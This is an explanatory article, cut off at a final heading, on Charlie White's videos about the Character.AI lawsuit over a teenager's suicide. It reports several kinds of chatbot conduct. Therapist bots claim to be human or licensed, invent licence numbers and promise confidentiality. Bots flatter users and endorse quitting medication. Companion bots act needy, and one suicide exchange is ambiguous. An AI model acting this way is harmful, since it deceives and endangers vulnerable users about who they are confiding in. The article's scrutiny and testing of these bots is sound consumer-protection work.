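# Charlie White's October 2024 video on the Character.AI teen suicide lawsuit

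## The death of Sewell Setzer, the lawsuit and the Daenerys chatbot

Charles "Charlie" White Jr. is an American YouTuber who posts on the channel penguinz0 and streams under the name MoistCr1TiKaL. The channel had 18.2 million subscribers in July 2026. He mostly comments in a monotone on internet culture, video games and the conduct of online platforms. In the Streams Charts profile *Who is MoistCr1tikaL?*, Murko calls his humour deadpan and his commentary sharp and straightforward. In October 2024 White made a video about a lawsuit against Character.AI, a website and app where people chat with AI characters, and tested one of the characters on camera. He then made a second video defending the first.

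The lawsuit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had used Character.AI for the last ten months of his life and had grown attached to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, a princess in the television series *Game of Thrones*. He called the chatbot Dany. His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

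### How Character.AI works

Users made most of the characters on the site. Garcia's complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), describes the steps. The user enters a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting. They can also add a longer "definition", usually sample dialogue showing how the character talks. They then choose whether to keep the character private, share it by link or make it public.

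All this text goes as context to a large language model, software that writes by predicting what is likely to come next. The model produces everything the character says after the greeting. The maker cannot read other people's conversations with the character or be sure that it will behave as described. A tester working on Garcia's side built a character based on Beth Dutton, from the series *Yellowstone*, with a written instruction that she would never kiss anyone, but she did so within a few exchanges. Another character, instructed never to curse, supplied a list of curse words on request. About two hours of testing by one party to a lawsuit cannot show how often such things happened. It does support Garcia's narrower point that the company's model, not an anonymous fan, wrote most of what her son read.

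A user had made Dany without official licensing, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbot company Character.ai adds safety measures after suicide of teen user*. The chat screen looked much like a phone's messaging app, including the three dots that appear while the other party is typing. A disclaimer in small print reminded users that everything characters say is made up. Chatting was free, and users could pay $9.99 a month for faster replies and other extras.

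The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google, where they led work on a chatbot called Meena. Google announced Meena in 2020 but held it back. Barron (2025), in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, quotes former Google employees on the reasons, a prominent one being how the model responded to suicidal users. The engineers could get it to respond properly to people who said outright that they wanted to die, but had much more trouble with people who only hinted at it.

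Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in November 2021 to start Character.AI, and opened the site to the public in September 2022. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the start-up's language model and brought both founders back as employees. Character.AI remained a separate company. The deal came a little over five months after Setzer's death, so it cannot by itself make Google answerable for what he read. Garcia's case against Google therefore depends on what she says happened before the deal.

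### Ten months on the site

Setzer began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday, according to the complaint. By May or June he was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom, and he quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. At the end of August he fell asleep in class after a very long session the previous day and received his first demerit at the school. Barron counts two more in September and seven in October. Late in the year he started paying for the monthly subscription with a card his parents had given him for snacks.

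His parents noticed the change but could not explain it. They went through his phone and found nothing worrying on his social media. They sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less social media. Neither they nor the therapist knew he was using Character.AI. His mother told the *New York Times* that Setzer had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child but had no earlier history of serious behavioural or mental health problems (Roose, 2024, *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*).

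Most of Setzer's conversations were with *Game of Thrones* characters, and from the summer on, mainly with Dany. Roose describes dozens of messages a day. Some of the chats were romantic or sexual, and in others the bot acted as a sympathetic friend who always wrote back. At one point it told him not to entertain the interest of other women. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without Dany. Roose reports that Setzer knew the bot was software, but Garcia alleges that a boy his age could not really grasp this.

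He also told Dany that he thought about suicide, and the bot's answers depended a good deal on his wording. Barron found that it would try to dissuade him when he used the word "suicide", but urged him to come when he wrote about coming to join her. Barron's explanation is that such a model follows the user's particular wording, which is close to the problem the Meena engineers had struggled with. The pattern did not always hold. In one explicit exchange about suicide that Garcia's lawyers quote in the complaint, Dany had asked whether he had a plan, and when he voiced doubts about it, the bot replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. The lawyers also allege that the bot kept returning to the subject after he had raised it.

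On 23 February 2024 Setzer talked back to a teacher, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He tried to get back to the site through his mother's Kindle and then her work computer. On the evening of 28 February he found the phone, exchanged a few messages with Dany and died soon afterwards. Know Your Meme's *Character.AI Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, wrongly dates his death to early February.

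### The therapist characters

White went on to test a character called Psychologist, and Setzer had used others of the same type. The complaint names two, "Are You Feeling Lonely" and "Therapist". It also reproduces screenshots of a self-described licensed CBT (cognitive behavioural therapy) therapist bot that had taken part in at least 27.4 million chats by August 2024. Garcia alleges that her son talked with this bot too. She does not allege that he used the Psychologist bot. Her lawyers mention characters with that label only as examples, first of bots that talk with teenagers and later of misleading professional titles. According to The Decoder, the Psychologist bot received 78 million messages in the year to January 2024.

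The strongest part of this complaint about therapist bots concerns their titles. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked a character called Mental Health Helper whether she was a real doctor, the character replied that she was a real person and not a bot. The advice Setzer got looks better, at least in the logs Barron describes. In September 2023 he told a character whose name Barron gives as "Are-you-feeling-okay" that he might kill himself. The bot asked him not to and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He replied that it did not understand. A human therapist could have alerted someone, as Garcia's lawyers point out, but no character on the site could do that.

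### What Garcia alleged

The complaint is stamped as filed on 22 October 2024. The lawyers dated their signatures the 23rd, and *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) also gives that as the filing date. The complaint is 93 pages long. Miller and Lennett's count of 126 includes the exhibits, which are chat transcripts.

Garcia's main theory is product liability, the rule that a maker can be held responsible for harm caused by a defective product. She alleges that Character.AI, knowing that children are especially easy to draw in, designed its bots to pass for people, with typing dots, hesitations such as "uhm" and characters that denied being software. She also alleges that the bots had sexual conversations with users who had said they were minors, including her son, and that the company presented the app as suitable for children of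 12 until about July 2024, when its rating in Apple's store rose to 17. The safer designs she lists include an adults-only service, parental controls and conspicuous warnings.

Garcia alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas knew about the risks because they had heard Google's safety objections to their earlier chatbot, and that they left Google to release the technology anyway. She also alleges that Google contributed enough money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI to count as its co-creator. The complaint makes this claim about Google "upon information and belief", which means that the plaintiff thinks it is true but cannot yet document it. Under a public partnership that began in May 2023, Character.AI used Google's cloud computing. A Google spokesperson denied that the company had any part in developing Character.AI.

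The eleven counts divide as follows. "Google" here includes its parent company, Alphabet.

| Count | Legal claim | What Garcia alleges | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Strict liability, failure to warn | The defendants knew of dangers to children and did not warn the public | All |
| II | Strict liability, defective design | The app imitated people and lacked adequate guardrails | Character.AI, Google |
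| III | Negligence per se (breach of a protective law) | The company broke laws against the sexual solicitation of minors | Character.AI |
| IV | Negligence, failure to warn | The company took too little care to inform children and parents | Character.AI |
| V | Negligence, defective design | A reasonable company would have designed a safer product | Character.AI |
| VI | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Releasing the app without guardrails and training on children's data was outrageous conduct | All |
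| VII | Wrongful death | These wrongs caused Setzer's death | All |
| VIII | Survivor action | The same wrongs entitle his survivors to damages | All |
| IX | Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from his fees and private data | All |
| X | Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Characters passed as humans and as qualified therapists | All |
| XI | Loss of consortium | Garcia lost her son's companionship | All |

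Character.AI therefore faced all eleven counts, Google eight and the founders seven. The complaint's opening summary includes Google in the negligence per se claim, but the heading of that count does not.

Strict liability requires a product with a defect that caused the harm, but not proof of carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Miller and Lennett that courts do not usually treat this sort of software as a product and are reluctant to attribute self-harm to a product. He thought the deceptive-practices claim was more promising.

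To argue that the app caused Setzer's death, Garcia's lawyers cite the speed of his decline after April 2023, his last conversation, and what they call his therapist's assessment that some sort of addiction was behind the decline. That assessment is weaker evidence than it sounds because, by the complaint's own account, the therapist was talking about social media and had never heard of Character.AI. The timing is suggestive, and the journal shows how much Dany had come to mean to him, but neither shows whether the app harmed an otherwise healthy boy or he turned to it because he was already in trouble.

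Garcia asked for damages and for court orders limiting the use of children's data and requiring both filters for harmful content and warnings to parents that the app was unsuitable for minors. She also sought "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models that the company had trained on improperly obtained data. A judge let the case go forward in May 2025, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing her. Fortune (2026) reported a settlement the following January, so her allegations never reached a jury.

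### The company's first response

Character.AI published a post about safety on 22 October, according to Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024). That fits the Associated Press report in ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, which dates the post to the day of the filing. Users noticed the same day that the site's Targaryen characters had disappeared from its search results. On 23 October the company wrote on X that it was "heartbroken" and offered its condolences to the family.

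A spokesperson told Axios that the company had added several safety measures over the previous six months. One was a pop-up that directs users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline when they type terms suggesting self-harm. Six months back from late October is late April, some two months after Setzer died. The company promised further changes:

- a model for under-18s that would be less likely to produce sensitive or suggestive content
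- better detection of messages that break the site's rules
- a notice after an hour of continuous use
- a revised disclaimer reminding users that the AI is not a real person

Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said in CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* that protections against sexual content and self-harm already existed, but that the experience was the same for users of any age. Many of the app's users were young. Laurie Segall, a journalist whose team had been testing the site, told the same programme that as of the week before, they had not seen any crisis resources appear when they typed about harming themselves.

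Ruoti also disputed part of Garcia's evidence. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and he said that Setzer had done this in a number of instances and had written the most sexually graphic replies himself. Garcia's lawyers acknowledge in the complaint that the word "edited" appears under some of the messages they recovered. They could not tell whether the originals were milder or worse, but they expected the company to have records that would show this. In his statement to CBS News, Ruoti did not suggest that Setzer had rewritten what Dany told him about suicide.

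## What White showed and said

White posted his first video about the case before the end of October 2024. This account of that video and the follow-up relies on Margarida Bastos's undated article for the website We Got This Covered on whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death. White warned about the dangers of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and illustrated them with a conversation he had with the Psychologist bot on Character.AI. Bastos found the conversation worrisome and thought it showed how badly the company's AI could blur real life and fiction. Her article does not include any of the bot's replies.

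White titled the second video "I Didn't Think This Would be Controversial". The title and his remark that people could "toss tomatoes" all they wanted suggest that viewers had objected to the first video, but Bastos does not explain who objected or why. White did not back down. He called it "dangerous and irresponsible" to offer AI that does all it can to pass for human. He had the same objection to bots that pass off what they offer as proper professional help or a genuine emotional relationship. He argued that more people would inevitably grow attached to chatbots because they could no longer tell what was real, with the bot "fighting tooth and nail constantly" to keep them believing.

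Several testers have since looked into the part of this claim that concerns how the bots behave. It is harder to determine whether people become attached because of a mistaken belief.

### The Psychologist bot

Sam Zaia, a psychology student from New Zealand, made the Psychologist bot for his own use. It became one of the most popular characters on the site. It had 78 million messages in the year to January 2024, 18 million of them since November, as Ragni reported in *Teens are reaching out to AI therapy bots at Character.ai* (2024). Its success surprised Zaia, who began a research project on why AI therapy appeals to people between 16 and 30, the site's main age group.

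By then, Character.AI had 475 bots of this kind in various languages. "Are you feeling OK?" had received 16.5 million messages and "Therapist" 12 million. The company played down the trend, pointing out that many users came for role-play and that an anime character, Raiden Shogun, had the most messages on the site, 282 million. It did not disclose how many people used each bot, so the 78 million messages could have come from a huge number of users or from far fewer who each wrote a lot.

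Theresa Plewman, a psychotherapist, told the BBC that the bot made hasty assumptions, though she thought its immediate replies could help people in crisis. The site's disclaimer always appeared with the bot's greeting. Zaia knew what the bot was because he had built it, but for a stranger the disclaimer was the main sign that the character called Psychologist was not a real psychologist.

### Why a chatbot playing a psychologist says it is human

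A language model gives every possible next word a probability based on all the words so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. On Character.AI, the text begins with the bot maker's description of the character. In *Artificial Humans*, Moëll (2025) describes building a psychologist bot on the site in November 2022. He supplied a picture, a starting prompt, keywords and a long description of a compassionate, curious, licensed clinical psychologist. He also gave the bot his own name to make it feel more human.

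The user's messages come after this material. Suppose a maker has described a character as a psychologist who helps people through hard times, and a user asks her whether she is a real person. The model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, in which nearly every psychologist is a person and would answer yes. "Yes, I'm a real psychologist" is therefore a much more likely continuation than "No, I'm a computer program." The model never checks whether the answer is true.

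The invented user now objects that the psychologist must be a bot. In the text so far, she has said she is real, and someone in her position would probably protest. So the model writes that she has been in practice for twelve years and understands why he is wary. If he asks for her licence number, it makes up a plausible one. Each false answer becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes the next one more likely. To the user this can look very much like fighting tooth and nail, but it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

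General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT usually identify themselves as AI because their developers train them to. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) quotes the head of the "AI psychiatry" team at the AI company Anthropic, who said its models predict what "a helpful, harmless, honest assistant character would say". On this view, an assistant that says it is software is also playing a character, but one that would say so. Such admissions are less useful on a role-play site, where a Daenerys chatbot that kept saying it was a language model would play the character badly. Whatever training keeps that chatbot in character is likely to keep a psychologist chatbot from saying it is AI.

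Makers can write instructions against this, but the instructions only make it less likely. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an association of nonprofit consumer groups, tested AI Studio, a Meta tool with which Instagram users make their own chatbots. Its testers instructed a therapist character not to say it was licensed. The bot still said that it had a licence in North Carolina and was working on one for Florida, and it gave a fake number when asked, according to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* (2025). The software can also invent many details from a short prompt. When a writer for eWeek typed only "Therapist" into the same tool, it generated a smiling middle-aged woman named Mindful Maven.

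The replies also depend partly on chance, because chatbots usually pick at random among the likelier words, in proportion to their probabilities. If "yes" had, say, a 90 per cent chance of being the first word, about one chat in ten would open differently. A single recorded conversation like White's can show that a character will claim to be human, but not how often it does so.

### What other testers found

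The most direct support for White's description comes from Meta's bots rather than Character.AI's. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reported several weeks of conversations with therapist characters on Meta's AI Studio, some made by other users and some by the reporter, Samantha Cole. One claimed a doctorate, a board certification and more than ten years' experience, gave a licence number and offered to guide her through checking it. Most of the therapy bots she pressed for credentials invented them. In a later conversation with the podcast network TWiT, Cole estimated that "probably 99%" of those she tried had said they were real therapists. Staff working for four US senators repeated the exercise and got many of the same results.

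Meta then changed how some of its bots answered questions about their credentials. When Cole tested them again in June for 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*, a bot that used to give out licence numbers refused. Asked why, it told her that it had been practising on a provisional licence, which had expired. It did not admit to being a chatbot. A therapist bot she had made herself still gave her a licence number. A "Mafia CEO" character, asked whether he was a licensed therapist, gave the same stock denial as the therapy bots. Meta had apparently set the denial to appear in response to a particular phrase, without changing the role-playing.

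The closest test of Character.AI itself is by Hengesbach and Winters, who work for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer research group, and the Consumer Federation of America. They searched the site for therapy characters and chose five of the most used. One researcher then had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. She posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who had recently switched to the antidepressant Prozac and was unhappy with both the drug and the psychiatrist.

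| Character | Its maker's description | Interactions by 14 January 2026 | One thing it did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | A compassionate "Therapist Character" | 7.3 million | Urged the user to set aside professional advice for a moment |
| Therapist ("North") | A licensed therapist | 1.3 million | Promised that the conversation would stay private |
| Therapy | A "virtual therapist" | 3.4 million | Claimed to have had trouble with medication itself |
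| Therapy bot | An "empathetic AI" | 1.8 million | Agreed that Prozac was doing more harm than good |
| Psychiatrist | A psychiatrist trained to diagnose and treat | 4.8 million | Judged the risks of coming off Prozac to be worth it |

All five chatbots promised confidentiality when asked, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to use and commercialise what people type. All five also flattered the user and echoed her complaints about the drug or the doctor. Two drew up plans for tapering off Prozac after first advising her to consult her psychiatrist. When she first mentioned stopping, the most popular Therapist asked whether she had talked to her doctor, but about fifteen messages later it was praising her bravery.

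There is less evidence on White's particular point. One of the five bots falsely claimed to be licensed. Hengesbach and Winters write that Character.AI bots may say they are human when asked, but they don't report how many of the five did. The Therapy character is perhaps the most telling case, because it described a personal history with medication even though its maker had openly called it virtual. Hengesbach had earlier described a similar moment in STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025). The bot told her "I've lived pieces of this too", and she wanted to close her laptop. The details match the conversation with the most popular Therapist, so the essay probably describes one of the five tests in more detail, not a sixth test.

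Character.AI had by then put two warnings on its therapist chats. In the one at the top, it told users that this was "not a real person or licensed professional" and no substitute for professional advice, but that warning vanished once they started typing. In the one at the bottom, which stayed, it described the character as AI and told users to treat everything the character said as fiction, which was blunter than the 2024 disclaimer. But the site still showed them a description of North as a licensed therapist, and the company's own rules forbade characters that give medical advice. Hengesbach and Winters leave open whether the warnings are enough. Hengesbach herself easily remembered that the chat was fiction, which she attributed to having invented her own half of it.

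### A psychologist and a princess

White, too, was an adult making a video, and he knew what the site was before he started. He also tested a therapist character, whereas Garcia's case centred on a romantic fictional one. He may not have been able to test a character like that, since, according to Know Your Meme, the Targaryen characters disappeared from the site's search results the day before the *New York Times* story appeared.

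The two kinds of character can mislead users in different ways. People do reach real psychologists through apps, so a user could easily believe a bot that claims to be one, and might put off seeing a doctor as a result. Daenerys Targaryen is fictional, so Setzer could hardly have taken the Dany bot for the actual princess, and Roose reported that he knew it was software. He might still have come to believe that the bot's affection was real, which White's complaint about false emotional connections would cover, but a chat with the Psychologist bot is not evidence that he did.

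White also could not have recreated Setzer's conversations by finding the right character, because a bot's replies depend on earlier messages, and Setzer had been exchanging them for ten months. The company had also been adding safety measures since the spring, so the site White used differed somewhat from the one Setzer had used. White's test is more relevant to a smaller part of the lawsuit, the allegation that therapist characters falsely claimed to be qualified people. If the Psychologist bot behaved as White described, the site still allowed this eight months after Setzer's death, even with the disclaimer in place.

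Later tests came closer to Setzer's situation. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, had researchers talk to Character.AI bots through accounts set up as children's, and some of the conversations turned romantic or sexual. Bots told these accounts that they were real humans, made up evidence for it, and cast doubt on trusted adults who disagreed. The researchers logged 173 instances of what they call emotional manipulation and addiction, a category that includes claims to be human but also bots demanding more of the child's time or claiming to feel abandoned. The findings suggest that claims to be human are not limited to characters with a professional title.

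The video journalist Caelan Conrad tested how chatbots answer someone who is suicidal. Conrad played that role for an hour with a "licensed cognitive behavioral therapist" on Character.AI and for another hour with Replika, a companion app whose chief executive had said it could talk people off the ledge. Wilkins, who reported on the experiment for Futurism, called the bots' advice wildly inappropriate.

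## Does the danger lie in believing a chatbot is human?

The passage that We Got This Covered quotes from White's second video contains a short argument. In steps, it goes like this:

1. The bots try to convince users that they are human and that the help or affection they offer is real.
2. Some users believe this, and they grow attached because they can no longer tell fiction from reality.
3. More people will therefore get attached in the same way.
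4. Offering such bots is therefore dangerous and irresponsible.

White predicted more attachment, not more deaths. He doesn't say in the quoted passage why attachment is dangerous, perhaps because Setzer's death seemed to make that obvious.

### Do the bots try to pass for human?

Later testers found many bots, on Character.AI and elsewhere, that claimed to be human. But Character.AI also told its users that everything characters say is made up. This somewhat weakens White's argument, since anyone who took the disclaimer seriously would also disbelieve a bot's claim to be human. The 2024 wording did not mention software, though. People who role-play on internet forums also make everything up, so a 14-year-old could read the notice and still wonder whether a person was typing. After the lawsuit, the company promised to revise the notice to tell users that the AI is not a real person, which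 would remove that doubt.

Character.AI openly marketed its characters as AI. *Litigation Case Study*, an account of Garcia's lawsuit by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, gives one of the company's slogans as "AI that feels alive". A customer who believed the slogan would know that the characters were AI but expect them to feel alive.

White's wording is also open to an objection about intent, because a language model continuing a script isn't necessarily trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who says on stage that he is a doctor isn't lying. In a *Nature* paper that Brogan describes in *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London proposed thinking of chatbots as actors playing a part.

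The comparison with an actor suits Dany better than the Psychologist bot. A theatre audience knows when the play ends, and an actor who plays a doctor will drop the part if someone stops him in the street and asks about a rash. The bot may go on playing the psychologist however serious the question is. A thing can also mislead people without any intent, as a fuel gauge stuck on full does. White could therefore stop saying that the bots try to mislead people and still hold that they often make false claims about themselves. Whether anyone at the company intended this matters a good deal when assigning blame, but much less when judging how dangerous the bots are.

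### What Setzer believed about Dany

Setzer himself is a difficult case for White. Roose wrote that the boy knew Dany was not a real person. A year later, Barron reported that Garcia had found a journal in her son's bedroom in which he wrote about Daenerys as though she were real. These reports don't necessarily conflict, since many people write that way about characters they love. Nobody could ask Setzer what he had meant.

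He may have known that Dany was software and still mistakenly believed that she loved him, or that he could go to her world. In messages from late 2023 that Barron quotes, he promised her that everything would be okay once they were together.

His notebook contains a hint of the second idea. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo cites *Washington Post* coverage of two teenagers, Setzer and Juliana Peralta, who talked regularly with chatbots before they died. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community devoted to "shifting" into alternate realities, where some recommend chatbots as an aid. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether stress and mental health struggles led to both.

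By Roose's account, White's phrase about people who can't "distinguish reality" applies to Setzer only if it also covers people who mistake simulated love for real love.

Users can make a similar mistake with therapist bots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers two articles on therapeutic misconception, in which users overestimate how much psychotherapeutic support a chatbot can give. They can do this even when they know the chatbot is a program.

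Garcia's complaint depends less on what her son believed than White's argument does. Her lawyers allege that the bots passed for people, but in the passage Barron quotes, they trace the harm to "highly sexualized, depressive" encounters with humanlike bots, which they say led to addictive and life-threatening behaviour. Garcia told CNN that the product was "designed to keep our kids addicted and to manipulate them", as Fortune reported. People can become addicted to a product while knowing what it is, as gamblers do with slot machines. Most of her case could therefore survive proof that Setzer knew Dany was a chatbot, although the claim about deceptive practices would be weaker.

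### Attachment without the mistake

Teenagers who have struggled with Character.AI describe something closer to Garcia's account. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied posts made on Reddit's Character.AI forum between January 2023 and April 2025. They searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", then had an AI model pick out posts whose writers seemed to be 13 to 17. On a test sample of 100 posts, the model agreed fairly well with a human reader (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A final check by hand left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

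One researcher then labelled the posts by theme, using six signs of behavioural addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. The same researcher also recorded why the teenagers had started and why they had stopped or cut down. These are some of the counts:

| What the writer described | Posts out of 318 |
|---|---|
| Frustration at their own use | 60 |
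| Attachment to a bot | 43 |
| Putting Character.AI ahead of everything else | 40 |
| Using it to cope with stress or distress | 39 |
| Loneliness or isolation as a reason for using it | 24 |
| Treating a bot as a companion or real person | 22 |
| Quitting and then going back | 15 |
| Using it as a creative outlet | 10 |

Namvarpour and colleagues write that users were "acutely aware" that they were dealing with a machine. One teenager felt anxious when away from the bot but felt bad while chatting because the bots were fake. Another couldn't sleep for fear that an update would take a chatbot lover away overnight, and wrote that both of them were terrified. This teenager presumably knew the lover was software, since the fear was about an update, but still thought of the bot as frightened.

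The counts cannot show how common such attachments are, because the researchers searched for the vocabulary of addiction. The forum is also a poor place to find people who mistake a bot for a human, since a boy who believed a real woman was writing to him would have little reason to ask users of an AI app for advice. The 22 posts about a "companion or real person" don't measure false belief either, because that label also covers romantic attachments among people who may have known they were attached to a bot.

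Still, the posts show that the danger can arise without this mistake, and research on the companion app Replika points the same way. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher who has studied Replika's users with Campos-Castillo, said in an interview that they formed lasting friendships and romances while "fully aware of its status" (Kokal, 2026, *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*). She added that people can know something isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient".

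A chatbot's neediness may be more dangerous than false claims to be human. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the research, describes companion bots that act as though they depend on the user's daily visits, which can make the user feel obliged to look after them. It also covers a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Dany also acted as though she depended on Setzer. In the late-2023 messages, she asked him to promise that he wouldn't leave her again and told him that she couldn't go on alone.

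White says that people get attached *because* they can no longer tell what is real, so his argument, as stated, depends on users mistaking the bot for a human. He could instead argue that needy, affectionate bots foster harmful attachments even in people who know they are talking to a bot. That argument fits Setzer's case better. It also implies a harder problem to solve, because a bot that discloses it is an AI could be just as absorbing.

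### Whether reminders would help

Lawmakers have mostly started from White's concern that users may believe a chatbot is human. New York's law, as Higley describes it, requires companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that no human is writing to them and that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar law in October 2025, focused more narrowly on minors. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include such notices.

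Laestadius and Campos-Castillo objected in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that users who seek out a chatbot for company generally know what it is, so reminding them may do little to prevent attachment. They also think reminders could do harm, as UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge or gossip about them, and confiding strengthens attachment. A lonely person may feel lonelier on hearing that their only confidant isn't a person. In the worst case, reminding a suicidal user that the companion doesn't exist in this reality might encourage them to try to leave this reality.

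The first point is much better supported than the others. The argument about confiding links separate findings, and nobody seems to have tested the whole chain. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that users already know the chatbot isn't human. If they do, a reminder could affect them only by bringing that fact to mind at the wrong moment, which is possible. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal when their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, but a malfunctioning companion differs from an on-screen notice. She also said that researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for experiments on people in crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold most of the relevant data.

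Laestadius still agrees with White that a chatbot should never deceive a user about whether it is human, and that the law should prohibit such deception. Requiring a truthful answer to a direct question is different from requiring a timed reminder in the middle of an emotional conversation.

Disclaimers are probably more useful to users of the Psychologist bot than they were to Setzer, who already knew that Dany was software. Someone about to change their medication on a supposed psychiatrist's advice may act differently if they learn that no psychiatrist is involved.

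### Later cases and the charge of moral panic

White's prediction of more cases soon seemed to come true. In December 2024 Garcia's lawyers filed a second suit against Character.AI, in Texas (Michigan Public, 2024). By mid-October 2025 families of teenagers had brought six suits against Character.AI or OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). Families of girls aged 12 to 14 filed three suits that September. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026), Meetali Jain, a lawyer behind the first wrongful-death cases against AI companies, says she has heard from hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency.

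These reports establish that many people believe chatbots harmed them or their relatives. They are weak evidence that chatbots caused the harm, partly because only people with such stories have good reason to contact Jain. Chatbot use has also grown substantially. In a RAND Corporation survey that The Washington Times (2026) covered, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. If chatbots had no effect on suicide and the suicide rate in this group were 10 in every 100,000 a year, about 820 of them would still die by suicide each year, and some of their phones would contain upsetting conversations.

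To show that chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to compare these users with similar young people who don't use them. The companies can't use the same arithmetic to clear themselves either, because a real increase could easily go unnoticed among so many deaths. If more people used chatbots, more would also become attached to them whether or not anyone was deceived, so the later cases don't confirm White's explanation even if they match his forecast.

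Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* goes further, treating the reaction to Setzer's death as the start of a familiar cycle in which public alarm far exceeds the evidence. Parents sued Ozzy Osbourne in 1985 over a song, the makers of the online game *EverQuest* in 2002, and Netflix in 2021 over the series *13 Reasons Why*. Such suits generally failed, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because families could not show that the work had caused the death. Researchers later concluded that watching *13 Reasons Why* did not predict youth suicide.

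The essay also disputes the complaint's reading of its most damaging exchange, in which Dany told Setzer that his doubts were no reason not to go through with a suicide plan. In the same reply, the character wept, told him that he couldn't think like that and begged him not to consider it. Freethink reads the line as a clumsy way of saying that there were better reasons to live than fear of pain. That is at least as plausible as the complaint's reading, and news reports that quoted the line alone were misleading. The essay also reads the later talk about coming home as an invitation into the fictional world. This is plausible too, but less reassuring, because a bot that treats such words as part of the story will miss what a suicidal boy may mean by them.

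The history of failed lawsuits is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a song is the same for every listener, whereas Dany answered one boy for months and adapted to what he wrote. Studies of television viewers can't settle how that affects someone, and Freethink accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people. The objection is also stronger against headlines blaming a chatbot for Setzer's death than against White's quoted remarks. In those, he called the bots dangerous but didn't claim that Dany had killed anyone.

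### What a student survey can show

The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, ran the largest recent survey on the question. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students in 21 American schools and school districts. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Students who used it in these ways tended to be lonelier and in poorer mental health, and more of them had a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The charity announced the results in October under the headline *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*.

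A survey that questions each student once can show how common something is and which things occur together, but not which came first. This is especially clear for a "history" of suicidal thoughts, which may have begun years before the student first used a chatbot. All the schools were enrolled in the charity's own programmes, so their students may differ from American students in general. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data leave it unclear whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or students already in distress are more likely to turn to AI.

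Some evidence suggests that distress comes first. The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health surveyed over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65% said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who hadn't known that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used it.

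A teenager's distress could precede their chatbot use, and the chatbot could still make it worse. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the charity's student survey, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest distress and chatbot use may each contribute to the other. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time, starting before they become attached to a chatbot.

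## Who was held responsible, by White, the press and the courts

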